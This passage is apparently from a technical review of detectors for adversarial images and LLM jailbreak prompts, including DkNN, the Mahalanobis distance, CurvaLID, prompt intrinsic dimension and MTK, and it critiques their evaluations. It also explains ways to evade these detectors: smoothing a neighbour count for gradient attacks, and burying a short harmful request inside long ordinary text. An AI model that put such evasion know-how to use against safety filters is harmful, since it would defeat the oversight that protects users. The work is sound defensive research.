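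The method, DkNN for short, finds the k nearest training images at each layer. For each possible label j it computes a nonconformity score:

α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

A high score means that the training data give little support to label j. To judge what counts as high, the method uses a calibration set of labelled images that played no part in training. The support for label j is

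p(x, j) = the share of calibration images whose score for their own true label is at least α(x, j)

The method predicts the label with the largest p. The prediction's credibility is that p, and its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p.

Suppose there are three layers, five neighbours per layer and two labels, "panda" and "bus". Ten calibration images have the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7.

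| Invented image | Panda neighbours at layers 1, 2, 3 | α for panda | α for bus | Prediction | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean panda | 5, 5, 4 | 1 | 14 | Panda | 0.6 |
| Adversarial panda | 4, 2, 0 | 9 | 6 | Bus | 0.1 |

For the adversarial image, "bus" has a score of 6, and only one calibration image scores that high. The prediction is still "bus" because "panda" fits even worse. Confidence is 1 for both images because the other label has no support in either case. Only credibility differs between the two images, so a detector should use it.

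A threshold on credibility also limits the false-positive rate. For example, a detector that flags images with credibility below 0.05 will flag at most about 5% of clean images like those in the calibration set.

### DkNN's original results

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer. DkNN was about as accurate as the original network on clean images, and it recovered some of the correct labels on adversarial images, as the next table shows. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes.

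| Dataset | FGSM: network / DkNN | BIM: network / DkNN | CW: network / DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% / 54.9% | 0.7% / 16.8% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3% / 28.6% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 4.7% / 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% / 22.3% | 6.5% / 13.6% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

DkNN did best on the CW attack, which makes only the change needed to cause an error and so leaves many of the image's neighbours in the correct class. It did much worse on BIM. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM gives images some real characteristics of the wrong class.

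Most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5. This is a weak result on its own, because a threshold of 0.5 could also flag up to half of all clean images. Credibility looked better when compared with the network's output probabilities, which were often above 0.9 for wrong answers on FGSM and BIM images.

Papernot and McDaniel also tested an attack designed to give an image the same first-layer neighbours as an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argue that the errors were partly reasonable, because the successful images had become ambiguous to people too or had turned into the wrong digit.

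### A neighbour count has a smooth approximation

In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the same settings and tested it against a stronger attack. Both attacks compared next could change each pixel by up to 0.2.

| Images | DkNN accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 98.83% |
| Papernot and McDaniel's attack | 88.91% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's attack | 17.44% |

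When Sitawarin and Wagner limited the overall length of the change instead, accuracy fell to zero. A few of their adversarial images, such as a "4" whose top had closed to look like a "9", would also mislead a person, but the average change was smaller than the older attack needed.

DkNN had looked robust partly because it counts neighbours, and gradients are of little use for attacking a count. Suppose a training image counts as a neighbour if it is within distance 4. It adds 1 to the count at distance 3.9 and 0 at 4.1. Between such jumps the count is constant, so its gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to search in. The attacker can replace the jump with a steep curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0. One such curve gives 0.6 at distance 3.9 and 0.4 at 4.1, and its gradient is never zero. The curve only has to approximate the count, because the attacker can check the result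 against the real detector.

The same reasoning applies to any detector that counts neighbours, ranks distances or compares labels. Such a detector resists ordinary gradient attacks because of how it calculates its score, and it can lose this resistance even if the adversarial images lie exactly where they did before.

Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility can't detect their attacks without a significant loss of accuracy on clean images. Clean images had an average credibility of 0.66. Adversarial images averaged 0.05 when the attack made the smallest change it could find. When it could make somewhat larger changes, their average rose to 0.38, while accuracy on them stayed below 1%. To flag an image with a credibility of 0.38, a detector might have to flag as many as 38% of clean images.

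A later defence kept the neighbour rule but changed the representation. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) classifies images by their nearest neighbours at one layer of a network that is meant to be insensitive to small changes. Such a network can't easily separate two very similar images from different classes, because its output can't change abruptly the way a neighbour rule's can.

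### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored neighbours with a summary of each class. They modelled the representations of each class as a Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at its mean and thins out in all directions. Each class has its own mean μ, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to a class is

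D² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

and the detector flags the image if the distance to the nearest class is too large.

Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of a class into account. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. A point at (4, 0) has D² = 16/4 = 4, so its distance is 2. A point at (0, 2) has D² = 4/0.25 = 16, so its distance is 4. The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance but much more unusual for this class.

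The summary is far smaller than a reference bank. With ten classes and 512 activations per image, the means and the covariance matrix contain about 267,000 numbers, while the representations of 50,000 training images contain 25.6 million. But the detector can't model a class with a more complicated shape. If a class consisted of two separate groups at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), its mean would be at (0, 0). An image there would have a distance of zero, but a nearest-neighbour rule would classify it as unusual because no training image was near it.

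Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by noting that Gaussians with a shared covariance give the same formula for class probabilities as the network's final layer. This doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian, because the formula depends only on how likely an image is under one class relative to another, and other distributions could give the same ratios. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network itself. This supports the model near the boundaries between classes, but a detector also depends on the density far from them.

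The full detector computes a score at several layers and combines the scores by logistic regression. Before scoring, it changes each image slightly to make it look more typical, which better separates clean images from unusual ones. The next table gives AUROCs for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. "Density" combines kernel density with the network's confidence.

| Attack tested | Attack used in training | Density | LID | Mahalanobis |
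|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Same | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | Same | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 |
| CW | Same | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 |
| BIM | FGSM | 0.162 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | FGSM | 0.768 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| CW | FGSM | 0.563 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

When both detectors were trained on the attack used for testing, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The density detector trained on FGSM ranked most BIM images as more normal than clean images. GradSafe similarly reversed the order for some jailbreaks.

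LID did much worse here than in Ma and colleagues' test, where its AUROC for CW attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.989. Lee and colleagues used larger networks and trained the detectors on 10% of the test images, while Ma and colleagues used 80%. Either difference could explain part of the lower score.

Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that their method raises the share of CW attacks caught, when 5% of clean images are flagged, from 82.9% to 95.8%. Their results section reports nearly the same figures as AUROCs, which is a much weaker claim. None of the attacks in this comparison took the detector into account. The Mahalanobis distance is also smooth, so it lacks the accidental protection against gradient attacks that a neighbour count has.

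### Where adversarial images lie at each layer

The experiments above differ on which layers best reveal an attack. In the first layers of the DkNN traffic-sign network, an adversarial image's neighbours had more distinct labels than a clean image's did, and the number of labels fell towards the output for both. With the LID detector on CIFAR-10, adversarial and clean images differed clearly only near the output. With the Mahalanobis distance, Lee and colleagues often got better results from earlier layers than from the final one, including on DeepFool images. These results are compatible because the studies used different scores, attacks and networks, but they mean that a developer can't choose one layer in advance and expect it to work for every attack.

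Raw pixels gave an even less reliable signal. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner re-tested applied principal component analysis to the image itself. On MNIST, adversarial images differed clearly from clean ones in the last components, the directions in which clean images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, where the pixels of real MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero and an attack usually makes some slightly positive. Such an image is off the surface of natural digits, but only because of how the dataset was prepared, and an attacker can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

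Carlini and Wagner also re-tested a statistical method that compares whole sets of images. It couldn't distinguish adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, even with 10,000 images in the set. The method relies on an approximation, so a difference may still exist, but the result is evidence that adversarial images don't form an obviously separate group in pixel space. They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones.

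These results count against the assumption that an attack must move an image far enough from the surface of natural images for a simple score to detect it. An attacker looks for any image that causes the error, and some of these images have normal detector scores.

### The Mahalanobis distance in 2026

Researchers have since applied both LID and the Mahalanobis distance to language models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis distance as a standard score for adversarial examples and uses it to detect jailbreak prompts. Its detector fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the features of ordinary prompts, both harmless and openly harmful, and flags a prompt as a likely jailbreak if its features are far from this distribution. The detector therefore targets disguised prompts and leaves openly harmful ones to the model's own refusals or another filter.

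The features, which come from several layers, vary by different amounts and are strongly correlated. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both if the covariance estimate is good. With few calibration prompts, the estimate can be unstable or impossible to invert, so the detector uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

Distance from the mean separated ordinary prompts well from those generated by JB-GCG, an attack introduced in the same paper. The paper reports that the detector also works on other types of jailbreak. But a harmless prompt in a language or format missing from the calibration set could lie as far from the mean as a jailbreak.

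## The shape of a prompt's token cloud

Kernel density, LID and DkNN compare an input with other examples. A language model represents a prompt as one vector per token, so a detector can instead measure the shape of the cloud of points these vectors form. Each token's neighbours are other tokens of the same prompt, so this measurement needs no reference bank. The detector still needs labelled prompts to learn which shapes go with attacks.

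*CURVALID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a curvature measured within each prompt with a local intrinsic dimension (LID) measured among prompts. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the dimension of each prompt's token cloud at every layer of a model.

### How CurvaLID works

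CurvaLID uses only the text of a prompt and never runs the guarded model. It has five steps:

1. RoBERTa, a small language model, turns each word into a vector.
2. A convolutional network, which combines the vectors of neighbouring words, learns to tell which of four benign collections a prompt came from. The collections are Orca, MMLU, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA.
3. The trained network processes benign and hostile prompts alike. Its two convolutional layers give a vector for each word position, and a later layer gives one vector of 128 numbers for the whole prompt.
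4. PromptLID is the LID of the whole-prompt vector. TextCurv is a curvature computed from the word vectors and averaged over the prompt, once for each convolutional layer.
5. A second small network takes these three numbers and labels the prompt benign or adversarial. It learns from examples of both.

Despite its name, PromptLID looks at neighbours among other prompts. If w is the distance to the k-th nearest prompt and a is the average distance to the nearer ones, the estimate is

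LID ≈ a / (w − a)

For points spread evenly in m dimensions, the average distance is m/(m + 1) times the largest, so the formula returns m. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1, and distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give an estimate of 9.

Adversarial prompts had an average PromptLID of 19.5, compared with 3.5 for benign ones. Yung and colleagues attribute this to adversarial prompts lying in sparser and more complex regions. A simpler explanation could be that adversarial prompts are farther from their neighbours. Adding 18 to each of the distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises the estimate from 1 to 10, even though the differences between the distances stay the same. The convolutional network has learned only to tell four sources apart, so a prompt from any other source, adversarial or not, could be far from all four.

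### Curvature between neighbouring words

The curvature of a path is the change in its direction per unit of distance travelled. For two consecutive word vectors u and v, Yung and colleagues define

TextCurv = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

where θ is the angle between the vectors in radians. Here are three invented pairs:

| Angle θ | Length of each vector | TextCurv |
|---|---|---|
| 60° (1.05) | 2 | 1.05 |
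| 60° (1.05) | 4 | 2.09 |
| 30° (0.52) | 4 | 1.05 |

The denominator stands in for distance travelled. Yung and colleagues chose it because they hypothesised that words with longer vectors carry more meaning, so a turn between two such words is a larger shift. They also prove that θ equals the difference between the directions of u and v in the plane that contains them. This is true of any two vectors, so it doesn't show that a word vector is the direction of a path. If the words were points along a path, the direction of travel would be v − u, and curvature would depend on how that difference changes from one pair of words to the next. TextCurv is closer to a weighted measure of how unlike neighbouring words are, which may still be useful for detection.

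In the RoBERTa vectors alone, average TextCurv was 5.42 for adversarial prompts and 4.91 for benign ones, a gap of 10%. After the convolutional layers, the gap was about 40%. Each vector combines three words at the first of these layers and five at the second.

### CurvaLID's results

The main test used 1,200 benign prompts, 300 from each collection, and 1,319 adversarial prompts from four sources: GCG, DAN, SAP (prompts written around eight harmful goals) and MathAttack. The table shows error rates calculated from the published accuracies.

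| Version or test | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full CurvaLID | 100% | 1.6% |
| PromptLID alone | 93.2% | 1.3% |
| TextCurv alone, second layer | 80.9% | 26.2% |
| No attacks in training, local outlier factor | 84.0% | 4.7% |
| No attacks in training, isolation forest | 90.2% | 9.0% |
| Benign test prompts from two new collections | 100% | 5.9% |

CurvaLID detects adversarial prompts mainly through PromptLID, an ordinary neighbourhood detector that compares prompts with one another. The part that measures geometry inside a prompt flags about a quarter of benign prompts when used alone.

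The last row is the most relevant to deployment. Yung and colleagues took their benign training data from Orca and MMLU and tested on AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. They emphasise that overall accuracy fell by only one point, but the false positive rate nearly quadrupled.

Some of the attacks also differ from the benign prompts in ways unrelated to harmful intent. Yung and colleagues generated one universal suffix with GCG and used it for all 349 GCG prompts, so the test provides little evidence about other suffixes. MathAttack alters maths problems to make a model calculate wrongly, and a detector could catch them by recognising word problems about apples and money. In another test, CurvaLID caught at least 98% of harmful prompts in each of nine languages, including Chinese and Swahili, but the benign prompts were in English, so a language identifier would have done just as well.

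CurvaLID also caught at least 97.6% of prompts from each of six other attacks, including PAIR, AutoDAN and persuasive paraphrases, but it also flagged up to 4.8% of benign prompts. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, doesn't test CurvaLID on adaptive attacks or pseudo-malicious prompts.

### Two failed attempts to measure dimension inside a prompt

Yung and colleagues first tried estimating LID within a single prompt. They took each word's RoBERTa vector, estimated LID from its neighbours in the same prompt, and averaged over the words. The averages ranged from 6.3 to 13.1 for the four benign collections and from 8.4 to 24.5 for the attacks. Scores varied so much within some collections that the two groups overlapped heavily.

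The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation or words such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the request. Removing them made the estimates much more stable but still didn't separate the groups.

They then estimated a single dimension for the whole cloud. This estimate separated the groups no better, and its correlation with prompt length was 0.92, so a detector based on it would mostly measure length.

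### Estimating dimension at every layer

Viswanathan and colleagues had more success with the hidden states of a large model. At each layer, they treated the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens as one cloud and estimated its dimension with GRIDE. For each token, this method divides the distance to a farther neighbour by the distance to a nearer one. As with LID, ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension.

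The simplest version uses the first and second neighbours. If μᵢ is the ratio for token i and the prompt has N tokens, the most likely dimension is

d = N / [the sum of log μᵢ for i from 1 to N]

Four tokens with ratios of 1.05, 1.08, 1.10 and 1.20 give a dimension of 9.9, while ratios of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 give 2.5. Viswanathan and colleagues mainly used the second and fourth neighbours, which requires a longer formula based on the same idea. The method assumes that tokens are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. The researchers checked this assumption and found it reasonable up to about 20 neighbours.

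They applied the method to 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large collection of documents from 22 sources, and kept the first 1,024 tokens of each so that length couldn't affect the comparison. The four models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B.

### Why the dimension peaks and rises when text is scrambled

The dimension generally rose to a peak in the early to middle layers and then fell, though in OPT the peak came at about layer 20 of 32. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the model combines words with their context in these layers. Plausibly, context first makes the vectors more varied, since two uses of the same word no longer look alike, and later layers reduce this variety to what the model needs to predict the next token. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

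To see what the peak depends on, they cut a text into blocks and shuffled them. Smaller blocks gave a higher peak. Tokens in a coherent passage share a subject, so their vectors tend to vary together and fill fewer dimensions. Shuffling removes much of this shared structure.

A second experiment replaced words with random ones but kept the order of the rest. Replacing 10% of the words already raised the dimension, and the effect levelled off at 40% to 60%.

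The effect of scrambling on dimension depends on which tokens make up the cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who built a cloud from the last tokens of many different texts and found that scrambling the texts lowered its dimension. Scrambling leaves less meaning to distinguish one text's last token from another's. Within a single prompt, it raises the dimension because the tokens have less meaning in common. The typical dimension also differed, at around 40 for the cloud of last tokens and around 10 for the tokens of one prompt.

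Prompts with a higher dimension also tended to have higher average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity. On OPT, the rank correlation was about 0.7. Viswanathan and colleagues explain part of this link with a simple calculation. If a model's next-token probabilities are drawn evenly from all possible distributions over D words, their expected entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is 1.93 for ten words and 2.60 for twenty. More directions of variation therefore go with more uncertainty, at least in this idealised case. *Intrinsic dimension of prompts in LLMs*, a blog post on the subject, extends the argument to earlier layers, because the predictions that can be read from a layer depend on its hidden states. But the link doesn't hold everywhere. Around layer 20 of Llama, a higher dimension went with lower entropy in the layer's own predictions.

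### Detecting malicious prompts

For detection, Viswanathan and colleagues ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, measured the dimension of its token cloud at every layer, and used these values as the inputs to logistic regression. The boundary is linear, as in an ordinary linear probe, but each input summarises the whole token cloud at one layer instead of being a single entry of a hidden state.

They compared this with a similar classifier based on the average entropy of the model's predictions at each layer, and with two language models trained as safety filters. The prompts had 500 to 1,000 tokens and came from three collections, which the paper labels Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack. Half of the prompts in each test set were benign.

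| Dataset | Dimension | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The paper's claim of 90% to 95% comes from these accuracies. The comparison favours the dimension and entropy classifiers because they were trained on prompts from the same collections as the test prompts, while the two safety filters were not. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on another, and they describe the transfer as robust.

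The paper doesn't report false positive rates. If 94% accuracy meant a 6% error rate on both attacks and benign prompts, and one prompt in a thousand was an attack, about 1.5% of flagged prompts would be attacks.

### The length limit

Viswanathan and colleagues consider the estimates reliable only for prompts of about 500 tokens or more. With N independent ratios, the simplest version has a typical error of about d/√N, where d is the dimension. That is 4% of the dimension for 500 tokens and 22% for 20. In short prompts, even a token's nearest neighbours may also be too far away for the assumption of even spacing to hold.

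Most of the plain requests in AdvBench are a single sentence, and a GCG suffix adds only about 20 tokens. Long role-plays such as DAN are better suited to the method. A second experiment measured accuracy separately for shorter prompts:

| Tokens in prompt | Malicious | Jailbreak | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 79% | 60% | 89% |
| 200–300 | 85% | 68% | 89% |
| 300–400 | 87% | 59% | 89% |
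| 400–500 | 91% | 68% | 88% |
| 500–600 | 97% | not reported | 97% |

The Jailbreak results on shorter prompts are hard to reconcile with the main test. In the main test, dimension scored 92% and entropy 65%, but on the shorter prompts dimension scored at most 68% and entropy at least 88%. Length could explain a fall for dimension, but not such a large rise for entropy. The main table may have the two Jailbreak values swapped, in which case dimension would not reach 90% on that dataset at any length.

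### Intent or form

The scrambling experiments already show that dimension responds to form. Shuffling the words of a harmless article raises its dimension but doesn't make it an attack. Conversely, a fluent jailbreak on a single subject has no obvious reason to have an unusual dimension. The detector's accuracy might therefore come from typical features of the attack collections, such as length, odd wording or subject matter. Several controls could separate these from harmful intent:

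| Possible cause | Useful control | What the two studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare prompts of equal length | Viswanathan and colleagues used bands of 100 tokens; Yung and colleagues removed benign prompts of below-median length |
| Fluency | Match attacks and benign prompts on perplexity | No matching; Yung and colleagues added spelling errors to benign prompts |
| Topic | Pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject | Not reported |
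| Template | Put harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates | Not reported |

On the Malicious and Attack collections, accuracy stayed well above chance within each length band, so length can't explain the whole result. Yung and colleagues' length check is weaker. It removed benign prompts shorter than 106 characters, but the rest could still be much shorter than a typical DAN prompt.

The fluency test misspelled one word in each benign sentence, and CurvaLID flagged only 1.5% of these prompts. In a second test, GPT-4o reordered the words of the adversarial prompts, and CurvaLID detected 98.7% of them. Neither test reordered the benign prompts this way, so it is unclear whether CurvaLID would also flag harmless text with unusual word order.

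A more basic problem is that Viswanathan and colleagues took the benign prompts in the Attack collection from the Pile, which consists largely of documents rather than messages to a chatbot. A classifier could therefore do well by distinguishing documents from instructions. Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy detector fell below chance when the benign prompts were changed, but Viswanathan and colleagues report no similar test of dimension, nor any test of it on pseudo-malicious prompts.

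They don't test an adaptive attacker either. Such an attacker could hide a short request in a long, ordinary text. Suppose 970 tokens of ordinary text alone would give a dimension of 10, and a 30-token request alone would give 20. If adding the request doesn't change the other tokens' ratios, the simplest formula gives 10.15 for the whole prompt. The full profile across layers might still help detect the request, but the request contributes only 3% of the ratios at each layer.

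Dimension also leaves out much of a cloud's shape. A straight line and a ring are both one-dimensional, but only the ring has a hole. Topological methods detect such differences by joining points within a certain distance of each other, then recording which separate groups and holes persist as that distance grows. Viswanathan and colleagues cite work by Gardinazzi and colleagues that tracks topological features of hidden states from layer to layer, and suggest that such features could complement dimension, but their own detector doesn't use them.

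## Tracking a prompt's neighbours through the layers: Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares a new prompt with a bank of prompts at every layer of the guarded model. The bank contains harmless and plain harmful prompts, so developers don't need to collect any jailbreaks. MTK looks for prompts that lie among harmful ones at some layers and among harmless ones at others. Zhang and colleagues published it in June 2026, along with the comparison that included GradSafe and Gradient Cuff.

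### A method first used on backdoors

MTK closely resembles TED, a backdoor detector described in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with a model's training so that a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. At each layer, TED ranks a set of clean examples by their distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest example from the class the model predicted.

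For a normal input, an example of the predicted class should rank at or near the top at every layer. An input with a trigger starts among examples of its true class and ends among examples of the attacker's target class, so the recorded position changes across the layers.

The hidden states of a jailbreak prompt might move in a similar way. The prompt contains a harmful request, so its hidden states should start out close to those of harmful prompts. If the jailbreak works, the model answers it as it would a harmless prompt, so its later hidden states should be closer to those of harmless prompts. MTK and TED share two authors, although the MTK paper doesn't cite TED.

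### How MTK works

The detector has four steps:

1. Build a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The benign ones are 300 from Dolly, 300 from Alpaca and 200 pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, MaliciousInstruct and PKU-SafeRLHF.
2. Run every reference prompt through the guarded model and save the last token's hidden state at each layer.
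3. Do the same for the new prompt. At each layer, sort all 1,600 reference prompts by their Euclidean distance from it, and average the positions of the ten nearest benign ones.
4. Compare the resulting sequence, which has one average per layer, with the sequences of benign prompts. Flag the new prompt if its sequence is unusual.

If the ten nearest reference prompts are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If benign and malicious prompts are randomly mixed around the new prompt, the ten nearest benign ones are at about every second position and the average is about 11. If all 800 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, the average is 805.5.

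The bank needs much more storage than a linear probe. For Llama-2-7B it holds 1,600 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 210 million, while a probe on one layer needs 4,097. But comparing a prompt with the whole bank takes only about 0.2 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 350 billion for running a 50-token prompt through the model.

### An example with six reference prompts

Suppose the model has four layers and the bank contains three benign prompts, B1 to B3, and three malicious ones, M1 to M3. To keep the example short, the detector records only the position of the nearest benign prompt, called its rank.

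| Layer | Order around a benign prompt | Rank | Order around a jailbreak | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **B1**, B2, M1, B3, M2, M3 | 1 | M2, M1, **B3**, M3, B1, B2 | 3 |
| 2 | **B2**, B1, B3, M1, M3, M2 | 1 | M1, M2, M3, **B3**, B2, B1 | 4 |
| 3 | **B1**, B3, B2, M1, M2, M3 | 1 | M2, **B3**, M1, B1, M3, B2 | 2 |
| 4 | **B3**, B1, B2, M2, M1, M3 | 1 | **B3**, M2, B1, B2, M1, M3 | 1 |

The benign prompt has the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 and the jailbreak has 3, 4, 2, 1. Their ranks differ in the earlier layers but are both 1 at layer 4, so a detector that used only the rank at layer 4 couldn't tell them apart.

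A plain harmful prompt might have the sequence 4, 4, 4, 4, which is also unusual for a benign prompt, so MTK would probably flag openly harmful requests too. However, Zhang and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks.

### How an isolation forest finds unusual sequences

An isolation forest detects unusual points by measuring how few random splits it takes to separate them from the rest. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of benign sequences. It picks a random layer and a random value between the lowest and highest average at that layer, then splits the sample at that value. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every sequence is alone.

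Suppose five benign sequences have averages of 5.5, 5.8, 6.1, 6.4 and 20 at some layer. A random cut between 5.5 and 20 has a 94% chance of falling between 6.4 and 20, which isolates 20 with a single cut. Isolating 5.8 takes at least two cuts, one on each side of it.

The anomaly score of a sequence is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the number of cuts needed to isolate it, averaged over the trees, and c is the number expected for a typical point. MTK uses 500 trees with 512 sequences each, which makes c about 11.6. A sequence that takes 11.6 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only four scores 0.79. For a false-positive budget of 5%, the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of benign sequences score above it.

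The forest makes all its cuts within the range of the benign training data. If the highest benign average at a layer is 20, the forest treats averages of 40 and 400 at that layer the same way. A few benign prompts with very high averages can also make similar jailbreaks look less unusual.

The choice of anomaly detector matters more than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe performance as consistently strong across all three detectors. Averaged over three attacks on Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.938 with the isolation forest, 0.878 with a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the benign data), and 0.814 with principal component analysis.

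### Whether MTK follows a trajectory

Zhang and colleagues describe MTK as tracking how a prompt moves from layer to layer. They plot the position of the nearest benign prompt minus that of the nearest malicious one. For AutoDAN jailbreaks, this difference repeatedly crosses zero, which they call "bumping".

However, the isolation forest doesn't use the order of the layers. Each cut uses the average at one layer, never the change between neighbouring layers. If a developer shuffled the 32 layers in the same way for every prompt, the detector would work just as well. MTK therefore measures whether a prompt has unusual neighbours at any of the layers, even if the prompt doesn't move back and forth.

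Zhang and colleagues also propose a model in which each hidden state is a mixture of three components:

h ≈ a₁·v_malicious + a₂·v_benign + a₃·v_jailbreak

where the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are positive or zero and add up to 1. A successful jailbreak would have a smaller malicious weight at many layers than the plain request it came from. The detector never estimates these weights, so its results don't test the model.

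A comparison of layers gives some support for using more than one. On both Llama models, all 32 layers together gave the best AUROC, while the deeper 16 alone still did well and beat the shallower 16. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, AutoDAN prompts were closest to malicious ones at about layers 16 to 20 and began to move towards benign ones after about layer 22, so the deeper half includes both stages. Zhao, Dou and Huang found jailbreaks closest to harmful prompts earlier, at layers 6 and 8, which might have suggested that the shallower half would do better.

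The paper doesn't test the ranks from each layer separately. More importantly, it doesn't compare the method with an ordinary linear probe trained on the same 1,600 reference prompts. That comparison would have shown how much of the performance comes from using neighbours and how much from the choice of reference prompts.

### Results on ten attacks

The main test used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, SAA, persuasive paraphrases, translation into Zulu, DrAttack (which splits a request into parts and reassembles them), jailbreaks shared online, and prompts from JailJudge, a benchmark for judging jailbreaks. For each attack, Zhang and colleagues compared 500 jailbreaks with 500 benign prompts from OR-Bench and the non-toxic part of ToxicChat.

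The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten attacks. SelfDefend uses a second language model, here GPT-3.5, to judge the prompt. SmoothLLM randomly changes 10% of the characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the guarded model's replies.

| Detector | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
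| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| HSF | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.808 | 0.710 |
| SaP | 0.633 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.532 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.537 | 0.578 |

MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. In six of those 31, its lead was less than 0.01, about the sampling error expected with 500 prompts of each kind. GradSafe and Gradient Cuff had lower mean AUROCs than MTK on every model.

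MTK's consistency is more impressive than its number of wins. Its AUROC ranged from 0.835, for SAA on Vicuna, to 0.990. HSF scored 0.976 for SAA on Vicuna but 0.002 for the same attack on Llama3, where it ranked nearly every jailbreak as more benign than the harmless prompts. HiddenDetect scored 0.088 for SAA on Llama3.

The rivals' scores warrant some caution. HSF used only the last token here, although its design allows several. Zhang and colleagues also excluded the detector from *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which has a reported average accuracy of 0.95, because it needs jailbreak examples for calibration. Yet their own table marks five of the seven rivals they included as needing jailbreak data too.

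SmoothLLM's scores from two tests are hard to reconcile, as Gradient Cuff's were. In a separate test on Llama2-7B, it caught 95% of GCG prompts and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary benign prompts and 4% of pseudo-malicious ones. This implies an AUROC of at least 0.89 for GCG against either kind of benign prompt. In the ten-attack test, its AUROC for GCG on the same model was only 0.551. Differences in the ToxicChat prompts or the settings might explain the gap.

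### Detection at low false positive rates

A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 could catch anywhere from 0% to about 99% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, by the bounds given earlier for Wang and colleagues' probes. The 95% true positive rate in the MTK paper's abstract is for GCG on Llama2-7B, and no equivalent rate has been published for the other nine attacks.

For GCG, Zhang and colleagues also report the rate at stricter thresholds. The figures in the last column hold if one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

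| FPR | MTK: attacks caught | HiddenDetect: attacks caught | HSF: attacks caught | Share of MTK's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 83% | 31% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% | 19% | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% | 12% | 16% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MTK did better than the other two but still missed four out of five attacks. This estimate is also very uncertain, because 0.1% of a test set of 500 benign prompts is half a prompt, so a single high-scoring prompt could change the result considerably.

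### Pseudo-malicious prompts

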